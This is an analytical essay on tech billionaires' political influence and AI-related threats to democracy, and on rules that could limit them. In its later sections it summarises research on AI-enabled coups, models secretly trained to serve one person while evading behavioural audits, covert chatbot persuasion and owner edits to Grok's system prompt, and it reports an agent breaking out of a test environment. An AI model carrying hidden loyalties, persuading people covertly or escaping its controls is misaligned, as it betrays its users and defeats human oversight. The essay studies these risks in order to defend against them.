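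Broockman and his colleagues argue instead that people in an industry share political leanings partly because people with those leanings enter it, and that their opinions are not based only on what is profitable. If so, conviction and self-interest overlap from the start. Someone who has always thought that regulators get in the way will sincerely object when regulators sue one of his companies.

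The survey also shows that regulation was likely to break the alliance with the Democrats. Biden's administration was toughest on crypto, mergers and AI, which are all matters of regulation. Malhotra told The Hill in 2024 that wealthy technology entrepreneurs had been "very left-wing" on most other issues. A founder who agrees with Democrats on most issues can still vote based on regulation if his company depends on it, and a survey of opinions does not show which issue will decide his vote.

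### What has changed since?

No comparable survey of founders' opinions seems to have appeared since 2018, so newer evidence has to come from votes and donations. Fortune (2025) reported that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump in 2024. Most of these voters are not founders or investors, but many work for people who are. Donations from the 100 richest Americans have swung sharply towards Republicans, according to a Washington Post analysis summarised by FlowingData (2025). The very rich therefore seem to have moved much further towards Republicans than Silicon Valley voters have.

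Kovács and Sels matched the founders of 1,125 American start-ups with voter records and found that people with similar politics started companies together more often than expected by chance. This was true even after accounting for founders' age, gender, location and industry. A founder in such a team could easily overestimate how many of his peers agree with him, whichever party he supports.

### The split among venture capitalists

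In July 2024 the investor Leslie Feinzaig grew frustrated that "a few loud voices in tech" were making the whole industry look pro-Trump. Feinzaig (2024) describes writing a three-paragraph pledge to support Harris and collecting signatures from more than 100 venture capitalists in under a week. The total soon passed 700, and *The VCs for Kamala Survey* (Snyder, 2024) later counted more than 800 signatories, who together managed $300 billion. They included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI.

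Snyder surveyed the people who had just signed the pledge for Harris, and 225 replied. Quartz reported that 89% of them strongly agreed that a "handful of billionaires" could not speak for the technology industry, another 9% agreed, and nobody disagreed. Harris supporters were bound to say this, so the survey cannot show how many investors preferred her.

David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners chose Harris, though he told ABC News (*Which candidate is better for tech innovation?*) that venture capitalists had "a lot of practical reasons" to support Trump. John O'Farrell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, broke with the firm's founders. Axios found that even crypto investors were divided. Since people with much the same financial interests chose different candidates, those interests cannot be the whole explanation. The signatories gave more weight to issues such as abortion rights, which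 Feinzaig told The Star (*Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies*, 2024) were "actually business issues" because they affected women at work.

Hoffman pursued the same interest inside the Democratic Party. He gave millions to Harris's side and said publicly that he hoped she would replace Khan. He wanted roughly the same merger policy as Andreessen. Unlike Andreessen, he thought Trump was a danger to democracy and the rule of law, and he was willing to accept a worse deal for his investments to keep Trump out of office.

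### Have critics mistaken a few loud men for a class?

The New York Review of Books concluded before the 2024 election that Trumpism was still "a minority tendency" among the technology elite, and everything above supports that. Sceptics can say that the movement's supposed philosophy is a minority tendency too. Andreessen and Horowitz asked for lower taxes and lighter rules, and none of their three arguments depends on Yarvin's ideas. DOGE's aims came mostly from older conservative plans, and Yarvin complains that Trump's government has ignored his advice. He gives long interviews and says outrageous things, so reporters looking for a Silicon Valley doctrine will find him much easier to write about than a dispute over securities law.

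The sceptics are right about the industry, but investors can have political influence without being typical of it. If all 800 signatories had each given Harris the legal maximum of $6,600 for the primary and general elections combined, they would have raised about $5.3 million. Musk spent roughly $291 million in the same election, 55 times as much. He also controlled X and a satellite system, which gave him a kind of power that investors do not gain by adding their signatures.

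Even that much money was not enough to decide the result. Harris's campaign raised more than Trump's and lost, and Republicans lost heavily in 2026 despite Musk's record spending. A few rich men gained influence in 2025 because they had backed the winner, who then gave some of them jobs and adopted their policies. They would have gained much less if Harris had won.

### How to tell conviction from interest

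The most useful evidence comes from cases where belief and profit conflict, such as Musk's support for the AfD. Tesla's sales in Germany fell by nearly half in 2025. Ageing models and Chinese competition contributed, but offending the politics of many electric-car buyers cannot have helped. Slobodian's view that Musk backs such parties because they are useful to his business is hard to reconcile with those losses. Conviction is a better explanation here, but it is conviction about immigration and national identity rather than about corporate monarchy or machines succeeding humans.

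Trump's $100,000 visa fee tested the other investors' support, because it raised costs for many technology employers. They complained little and stayed with him. They may have done so out of loyalty or fear, or because they judged that his policies on crypto and AI were worth more to them than cheaper visas. Private messages from before 2024 would help to distinguish these motives, especially any that discussed elections or courts without mentioning a company's interests.

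The next two years will better test whether ideology or self-interest drives these donors. If Democrats in Congress offer lenient rules on crypto and AI, donors who care mainly about business should move some of their money to them. Donors who keep funding politicians willing to defy the courts, even when those politicians offer their companies worse terms, will have shown that they want something besides profit. Shephard (2026), in *There's One Group That Still Loves Trump*, found billionaires spending heavily for the president as late as September, so the change of tone in November may be slight or temporary.

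Knowing an investor's motive helps to predict what he will do next, though it makes no difference to a legislator who drops a bill for fear of an advertising campaign, or to a family that ICE finds with Palantir's software. An investor who wants profit will usually adapt when the law or the government changes, while a committed opponent of democracy will look for another way around the change. But an investor without fixed beliefs can be just as useful to an authoritarian president, because he has no reason to refuse the president as long as he profits. The signatories who opposed Trump even though they expected him to be better for their investments had such a reason.

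## What does AI add to the danger?

AI could let a handful of people do what has always required the cooperation of thousands. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers and officials to go along, and a company owner who wants to cheat needs engineers to keep quiet. Software that does their jobs cannot resign, and it refuses an order only if its makers have trained it to. Nobody has seized power this way, and armies still consist of people. But an owner can already change overnight what a chatbot tells millions of users, as Musk's Grok has shown.

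### The power to refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of the elite KGB unit chosen for the job refused, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had disobeyed. The lawmakers voted to end martial law that night.

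A plot can also fail before it starts because someone reports it. Suppose it needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all stay silent is about 0.6%. If AI did so much of the work that the plot needed only three people, that chance would be about 86%.

Yarvin relied on this when he defended the weapon locks in his joint-stock state. An army of machines would remove that protection and the sympathy between voters and citizen-soldiers that he admitted exists in democracies.

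### Three routes to a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute. His interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

AI could give a leader a workforce that carries out illegal orders. The leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI gradually, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, and the systems would take orders from the top, as the people did. Once enough of the army and the ministries run on AI, the leader can give an illegal order without needing any human being to carry it out. This can happen even if nobody planned it from the start, as long as no one built the systems to refuse illegal orders.

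Someone inside an AI laboratory could train a model to serve one person secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. The army could then test the model, find nothing wrong and install it. Because laboratories use their current models to help build the next ones, the secret loyalty could spread to later models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that small test models secretly favouring one politician mostly passed audits that examined only their behaviour, while checks of the training data worked better.

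A few people could keep **exclusive access** to the strongest models and use them for strategy, propaganda, hacking or weapons design. Their advantage could grow quickly if AI also speeds up AI research. If a laboratory is three months ahead of its rivals and its models make research four times faster, its lead would be worth a year of progress at the old pace, even if the rivals get the same speedup three months later.

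What each route offers depends on who is using it.

| Route | An investor | A founder who controls a laboratory | A head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal workforce | Can replace staff at his own firm | Can run the laboratory without employees who might object | Can replace soldiers and officials who might disobey |
| Hidden loyalties | Would need accomplices inside the laboratory | Can order the training, if a few engineers agree | Can press a supplier to do it |
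| Exclusive access | Can ask for early use but has no right to it | Decides who uses unreleased models | Can demand access through contracts or emergency powers |

Investors get the least from all three. A fund that owns a thousandth of Anthropic cannot tell Anthropic's engineers how to train a model, and Thiel's stakes in AI companies give him wealth and contacts but no control over a leading laboratory. Musk is in a much stronger position because he controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. No board could stop him from misusing a model, though nothing suggests that he has planted a hidden loyalty in one or plans to.

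A president attempting a coup would start with the largest advantage, because he already commands the army and officials are used to obeying him. He would need AI only to replace the people who might refuse an illegal order. The most likely AI-enabled coup is therefore one led by a head of state with help from a willing supplier.

### How near are the conditions?

Exclusive access is the condition closest to being met. The leading laboratories say they have stronger models than they have released, run large teams of agents and leave a growing share of their research to AI. So a small group at the top of a laboratory can already use abilities that nobody outside has. But so far several laboratories have models of similar strength, and the best freely downloadable models are only some months behind. Anyone trying to use a secret model against a country would face defenders with models nearly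 as good.

A loyal AI workforce for office work is also getting nearer. When software like Palantir's speeds up searches, an agency needs fewer officials to find the same number of people, so fewer officials have the chance to object. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon wanted models without the supplier's limits, which would leave the government's lawyers to decide what counts as a lawful order. AI is much further from doing the physical work. Arresting the members of a parliament still takes people, because no country has enough reliable robots to do it.

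Rivalry between laboratories offers some protection, but it also gives each laboratory a reason to rush its checks. That protection would disappear if a government took over the leading laboratories or made all of them accept the same terms.

Governments also have power over companies. They can arrest a founder, cancel his contracts or send police to his data centres, so an owner with a powerful model but no army would probably lose a direct fight with the state. But the same power would help a head of state who was trying to seize control himself, because the more easily he can force AI companies to obey him, the more he could do with their models.

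Technical failure may be the biggest obstacle to an AI-enabled coup for now. DOGE's AI tool got the value of some government contracts badly wrong. A similar mistake during a coup could expose the plot, and plotters cannot hold a full rehearsal to catch errors beforehand. They would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting under *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seize power with AI could not easily use other people to control it, so a system with its own goals could take power itself. Prudent plotters would recognize this risk, but a desperate one might go ahead anyway.

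### Grok and its owner

Grok is the best public example of an owner's views influencing a model. xAI runs it on X, where users can question it in public, so people quickly notice its lapses.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added it without approval |
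| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to its instructions |
| Early July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Faulty code had made it copy extremist posts on X |
| Mid-July 2025 | Looked up Musk's posts before answering divisive questions | It had inferred that it should match its company's views |
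| November 2025 | Ranked Musk above leading athletes and thinkers | Users had manipulated it with "adversarial prompting" |

Some of these explanations are plausible. Musk had nothing to gain from a chatbot that praised Hitler, and models often pick up odd habits from their training data. But the February and May changes both favoured causes that Musk had promoted, and both came from a few sentences in the system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering, reproduces Grok 4's system prompt. It lets the model ignore users who demand a partisan answer and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. An owner can rewrite such a line in a minute, without retraining the model.

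Musk's own influence on Grok was clearest in July 2025. On 10 July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation. Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The New York Times later tested successive versions and found that updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers to some social questions moved left, so even a determined owner may not get exactly the model he wants.

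Studies disagree about Grok's overall lean. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) notes that some tests place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it was the only one of eight models to lean right. Grok stood out more clearly in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which compared the positions of six models on 107 propositions before Sweden's election. Its answers correlated least with the other models' answers, at 0.627 on average. The scores below run from −2 (full opposition) to +2 (full support).

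| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

On three of these four proposals, the other models leaned the same way as Grok, but less strongly. The scores also cannot show whether xAI intended the difference, because training on different text might have produced it by accident.

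xAI also uses its model to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that presents itself as less biased than Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a language classifier to compare how conservative the author of each politician's biography seems on the two sites. Both report, for instance, that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". In February 2026 nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones.

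Koch and Posztos compared the Grokipedia pages of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's super PAC had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 in similar races without its money, and found no extra shift in the first group. If Musk were using Grokipedia to help his candidates, the Republicans his super PAC supported should have received the friendliest treatment. The results best fit a pattern of exaggeration, in which Grokipedia makes conservatives sound more conservative and the most liberal politicians more liberal, as if each one's supporters had written the page. The classifier cannot distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions in more detail, so part of the difference may be harmless.

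Even an owner who never alters his model may have too much power over its users. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies to algorithms the old idea that a slave with a kind master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment without answering to anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, and his test is whether someone can interfere in another person's choices at will and with impunity. Musk can clearly interfere with Grok's users at will. Whether he can do so with impunity is less clear, since adults who dislike Grok can switch to another chatbot, but pupils in El Salvador can't switch because their government has agreed to put Grok in their schools.

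### Can chatbots change votes?

Chatbots can persuade people who know they are in an argument. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The conversations swayed even people with strong loyalties, such as Trump supporters talking to a chatbot that favoured Harris.

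A company that wanted to swing an election would probably prefer to do it secretly, but that turns out to be much harder than persuading people openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, while others used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that argued openly.

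Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, to about the 64th percentile. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators could control open persuasion more easily and customers would resent it.

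This is less reassuring in a very close election. Suppose hidden persuasion had the same effect on votes and reached a fifth of the electorate. In an evenly divided state, about 1.4% of those users would switch sides, or 0.27% of all voters, and the margin would change by about half a percentage point. Joe Biden won Arizona and Georgia by less than that in 2020. The real effect would probably be smaller. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because people have weak opinions about it, while most voters feel strongly about presidential candidates. A company would also have to hide the scheme from its own staff and from outsiders who test its models.

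At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June 2026, Thiel called Anthropic a "woke liberal company" that was winning the AI race and could "rig the elections in 2028" for the Democrats, according to *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig* (Kew, 2026), an article from the pro-Trump site The Gateway Pundit. He added that Anthropic would "completely outwit" any attempt by Musk to counter it through X. Anthropic declined to comment and pointed to an earlier statement on elections and political bias.

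Thiel offered no evidence that Anthropic intends anything of the kind, and his own Founders Fund had invested in the company that February. But his warning is similar to the one critics make about Musk, that a private company with the best models and strong political opinions could use its models to promote those opinions. If that concern is fair for Grok, it also applies to Claude, particularly since Claude did best in the persuasion tests. The difference so far is that Grok's owner has publicly ordered changes to its political answers, and no comparable episode involving Claude is on record.

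Thiel's position is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of regulation, since someone who believes that a company could rig the next presidential election has a strong reason to want inspectors inside it. At the same festival, he said that the pope, who had called for rules on AI, was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026), a report for CNN. In October, at private lectures in Nashville, he presented AI regulation as a step towards "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

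### The slower route

People could lose their power over governments without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because neither can function without people. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which historically gave them a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

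Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. If it neglects schools and wages fall by a tenth, it loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies supply most of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same fall in wages costs it 1%. Ministers might still care about schools, but they would have much less financial reason to.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. The Gulf monarchies that now own shares in the AI laboratories are the standard examples. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of important families and the army, and people who pay little tax have less to bargain with. AI would strengthen rulers more than oil does, because it could also do police work and predict protests before they grew. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that few people could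 understand.

This account doesn't depend on anyone wanting power. Firms replace workers because their competitors do, and states automate their armies because other states do. The winners then spend some of their profits to keep the rules that made them rich. The AI industry's election spending is a small example of that last step, although it went badly in 2026.

Norway's history suggests that human voters could stay in charge by taxing automated companies, as Moravec expected. Norway became rich from oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong elections and courts beforehand. Similarly, pensioners in many countries pay little tax on wages, but politicians still court them because they vote. Both examples depend on governments that obey election results, however. If soldiers and officials can no longer refuse orders, voters have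 less protection against a government that ignores those results.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe trends that reinforce one another but ignore those that would slow them down, so society seems to slide towards disaster without resistance. He expects people to organise, countries to take different paths, and serious conflict to begin well before AI can do everything, because people react to what they expect.

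American politics in 2026 supports his view so far, since voters turned against data centres and candidates competed to sound tougher on AI safety. But those voters still had jobs, paid taxes and could threaten a politician's career. Kulveit and colleagues describe a time when people have lost much of that leverage, so early resistance matters mainly if it produces rules that last until then.

### What would belief in AI succession change?

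The head of an AI laboratory who thinks it would be right for AI to replace humanity has less reason to spend money on keeping humans in control. Suppose a safety test would delay a new model at a cost of $1 billion and reduce the chance of losing control by 0.1 percentage points. The test is worth the money to him only if he values keeping control at more than $1 trillion. Most people who want their children to have a future would value it far more highly, but a committed successionist might value it at close to zero.

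Successionism conflicts with the aims of an AI-enabled coup, because a would-be dictator wants machines that obey him, while a successionist is willing to let them stop obeying anyone. Critics who accuse the same investors of both ambitions need to say which one they mean. The two dangers can still combine if someone plotting a coup puts AI in charge of an army, and nobody has tested whether that AI can be controlled because someone else didn't care.

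No public evidence shows that successionist belief led a company to release a model, cut a safety team or skip a test. Sun describes influential people who don't mind whether humans stay in control, but names neither the people nor anything they did about it. Competition and profit would lead a company to make the same choices, so even if the belief were proven, its effect would be hard to isolate. The clearest case of successionism affecting a company is one of opposition to it. Musk says he helped to found OpenAI because Page was indifferent to human survival.

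## Which rules would limit the danger?

American courts have ruled out a cap on election spending, the most obvious remedy, but narrower rules remain possible. The safest ones show where money goes, remove an official's financial stake or give the state a second supplier, and they don't require much trust in whoever holds office. Letting the government decide which AI models companies may release would restrain owners far more, but a president could also use that power against his critics.

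### Election money

Super PACs exist because of two court decisions in 2010. In Citizens United, the Supreme Court gave corporations a First Amendment right to unlimited election spending, according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). Two months later, in SpeechNow, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 limit on gifts to groups that only spend independently. It reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt a politician, neither can a gift to such a group. The Supreme Court has never reviewed the SpeechNow ruling.

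In June 2026 the Supreme Court loosened the rules again in NRSC v. FEC, a case that Vance had helped to bring in November 2022, when he was running for the Senate. The court voted 6 to 3, according to NOTUS, to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains the court's view that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent corruption or the appearance of it. The court defined corruption as a contribution made in exchange for an official act, so preventing "undue influence" does not justify a limit.

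That definition does not cover the tactic that made Fairshake feared, which was spending $40 million to defeat one senator as a warning to the rest. Such spending involves no exchange with anyone, so Congress cannot limit it on those grounds.

The decision may still weaken super PACs slightly. The law firm Covington expects spending power to shift towards the national parties (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026), and limits on individual gifts to parties remain in place. One person could give a national party committee's main account $44,300 in 2026, about a ten-thousandth of what Musk gave Republicans for the midterms.

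Campaigners in two states have looked for a way around these rulings. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 yearly limit on gifts to super PACs in state elections. A federal judge blocked it in July 2025, and its supporters appealed. They argue that a donor can bribe a politician through a super PAC as easily as through a campaign, which at least fits the Court's definition of corruption. States decide what powers corporations have, so campaigners in Montana proposed that their state stop granting corporations the power to spend on politics. Montana's Supreme Court rejected the first version in January 2026 for putting several constitutional changes into one vote, and the campaigners rewrote it as an ordinary law. Even if such a law survived, it would restrain Coinbase, but Musk could still give his own money.

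Disclosure rules have a firmer legal basis, because the Court relied on disclosure in NRSC as one reason the party limits were unnecessary. Congress could require committees to name the firms that ultimately do the work, which would show where Leading the Future's payments to its two Delaware companies went. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would make nonprofits that spend on elections name their large donors. Republicans have blocked it each time.

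The best objection to disclosure is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. A disclosure threshold of $10,000 would protect most ordinary members while still revealing a $25 million gift. Enforcement is a harder problem, since the Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four votes to act and had too few members to rule on the complaint against Leading the Future. A complainant can go to court when the FEC fails to act, but a ruling may come long after the election.

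### Officials with investments

Sacks could receive waivers because the official who appoints an adviser can also excuse him from the conflict-of-interest law, after consulting the government's ethics office where practicable. Congress could ban waivers for anyone who makes policy for an industry he invests in, and require all other waivers to state the value of the adviser's holdings in dollars. A flat ban would not depend on an independent ethics office, which matters because Trump fired that office's head.

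Selling is also more expensive for part-time advisers than it should be. An investor who sells $100 million of shares that cost him almost nothing would owe about $24 million in federal tax. If the government orders a full-time official to sell, he can postpone that tax by moving the money into Treasury bonds or broad funds, but the law excludes special government employees like Sacks. Extending the postponement to them would remove a fair excuse for keeping the shares.

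In February 2025 the Democratic congressman Mark Pocan introduced the ELON MUSK Act, a bill to stop such employees from holding federal contracts. The Republican House did not pass it. Defenders of the present system say strict rules would keep out people who understand technology. That is a good reason to let investors give advice, as they do on the president's science council, but a poor one for letting them negotiate chip sales. Stakes in private start-ups are hard to sell quickly, so a workable rule would also have to let officials stand aside from decisions affecting their stakes until they find a buyer. These rules would not apply to the president or vice-president, whom the conflict-of-interest law exempts.

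### Suppliers the state cannot replace

Federal law already commits the Pentagon to keeping at least two families of launch rockets available. In 2026 the Pentagon had contracts with three companies and still could not book some missions, because SpaceX declined and both rivals were in trouble. A second supplier helps only if its rockets are flying, so the Pentagon has to pay it even in years with few launches. If SpaceX charges $100 million a launch and a rival charges $150 million, giving the rival five of twenty launches adds $250 million to a $2 billion bill. Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying 12.5% more, but the extra money would let the Pentagon refuse SpaceX's terms.

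Contracts can also forbid a sudden shut-off. A satellite company could promise a year's notice before withdrawing a service, and agree to change coverage in a war zone only on the customer's written order. A lawsuit would not reconnect a drone during a battle, so the customer also needs technical control of the service. Musk said the American government would have such control over Starshield. Smaller customers such as Ukraine have much less power to demand it.

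The government shouldn't be able to force a supplier to allow every use of its product. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to do that to Anthropic. A fairer rule would let a company refuse certain uses before it signs a contract, hold it to the agreed service afterwards, and stop the government from punishing it for refusing. Lin's order points in this direction, but the appeals court in Washington has ruled the other way on a parallel law.

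European governments have begun paying for replacements for American technology. In December 2024 the European Union signed contracts for IRIS², a secure network of about 290 satellites that will cost €10.6 billion and is due to be in full service around 2030. Starlink already has thousands of satellites. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied cutting off the court. Europeans therefore have to consider what an American president might do, as well as what the companies' owners might do. The main objection to replacements is their cost. They may also be late and worse than the American originals, and a single European supplier would have the same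 power over its customers.

### Have boards ever restrained a founder?

The most direct way to limit Musk's control of SpaceX would be to make the extra votes on his ten-vote shares expire. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants such shares to become ordinary ones within seven years of a company's listing. But founders choose the share structure before they sell to the public, and stock exchanges compete for their listings. If the extra votes did expire, ordinary shareholders would be able to dismiss the chief executive, but that would not necessarily make the company safer for democracy, because most of them want profit.

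Shareholder lawsuits have restrained Musk only briefly. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion, in a case brought by a man who owned nine shares. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, where a 2025 law lets companies bar such suits by anyone holding less than 3% of the shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025.

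Investors have sometimes removed founders who held special voting shares. Travis Kalanick left Uber in 2017 after several large investors demanded it, and Adam Neumann gave up control of WeWork in 2019 when the company was short of cash. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In each case the outcome depended more on the people who could withhold money or labour than on the formal rules. A founder who has his own fortune, and whose engineers are mostly AI, will depend less on investors and employees.

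Public-benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, have the same weakness. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are public-benefit corporations, and xAI stopped being one in 2024. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the trust an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. No public record shows the trust overruling the founders, so its strength in a crisis is unknown.

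### Rules for models and laboratories

**Audits for hidden loyalties**, which Davidson and his colleagues recommend, would check whether a model has been trained to secretly serve one person. Tests of behaviour alone mostly miss such loyalties, so auditors would also need the training data and a record of who changed it. Companies will resist showing these to outsiders, and may choose lenient auditors if they are paying for the audits.

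*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes a federal law requiring audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei's earlier essay proposes mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A model secretly loyal to its owner could pass all four tests, because it would still be under someone's control, so Congress would have to explicitly require a test for secret loyalty.

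**Published rules against seizing power** would require a model to refuse to help anyone, including its maker, take or keep power unlawfully. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude contains such a rule. Publication lets outsiders check whether a model follows the rule, but a company can retrain a model and a government may demand a version without it. Models would also have to judge what is lawful, sometimes in an emergency, and a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths. For autonomous weapons, Amodei would therefore give a court or legal panel an "off switch". He would also ban the use of these weapons inside the country. The off switch would be a safeguard only if the court or panel used it well, and an enemy might try to steal it.

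**Disclosure of internal models** would let outsiders know when a company has a much stronger model than any it sells. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Companies object that more detail would help rivals and hackers, so the most detailed disclosures could go only to a few officials with security clearances in more than one branch of government.

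**Whistleblower protection** is cheaper and needs no new agency. California's SB 53 includes it, and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal version in 2025. If legal protection raised each member's chance of reporting a three-person plot from 5% to 20%, the chance that all three stay silent would drop from 86% to 51%. But employees could leak trade secrets or report things they have misunderstood, so these laws usually protect reports to regulators more strongly than posts on social media. The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws puts California's protections at risk.

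**Shared access** would stop presidents and companies from being the only ones with the best models. The executive branch already has an advantage. In May, NIST (2026), the government's standards institute, described agreements that let its AI centre test models, often with their safeguards reduced or removed, and let evaluators from across government take part. Congress and the courts have no comparable access. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the government uses against them. More users would mean more chances for theft, and someone would have to pay for a poor defendant's computing power. But ordinary access to a strong model, with its safeguards in place, would be enough for most court cases.

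### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve. A laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

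Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better one that gives them one in four has a perplexity of 4.

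The perplexity score takes little computing power to calculate, but laboratories would have to use the same hidden text and allow for models that divide words differently. Laboratories can also make a system more capable without improving its perplexity, by training it further on solving problems or running many copies as a team. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more capable system than its rivals.

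Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh. OpenAI reports that it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a test environment, though a company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

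There are four possible enforcers, and each has a serious problem.

- **The companies.** Six signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."
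- **The White House.** It could act fastest, but a president could tighten limits for a critic and relax them for a donor.
- **An agency created by Congress.** It could have published standards and answer to the courts, but Trump could veto the law or appoint a loyal director.
- **An international body.** This could cover Chinese laboratories too, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two countries have agreed only on smaller steps, such as a hotline for reporting incidents.

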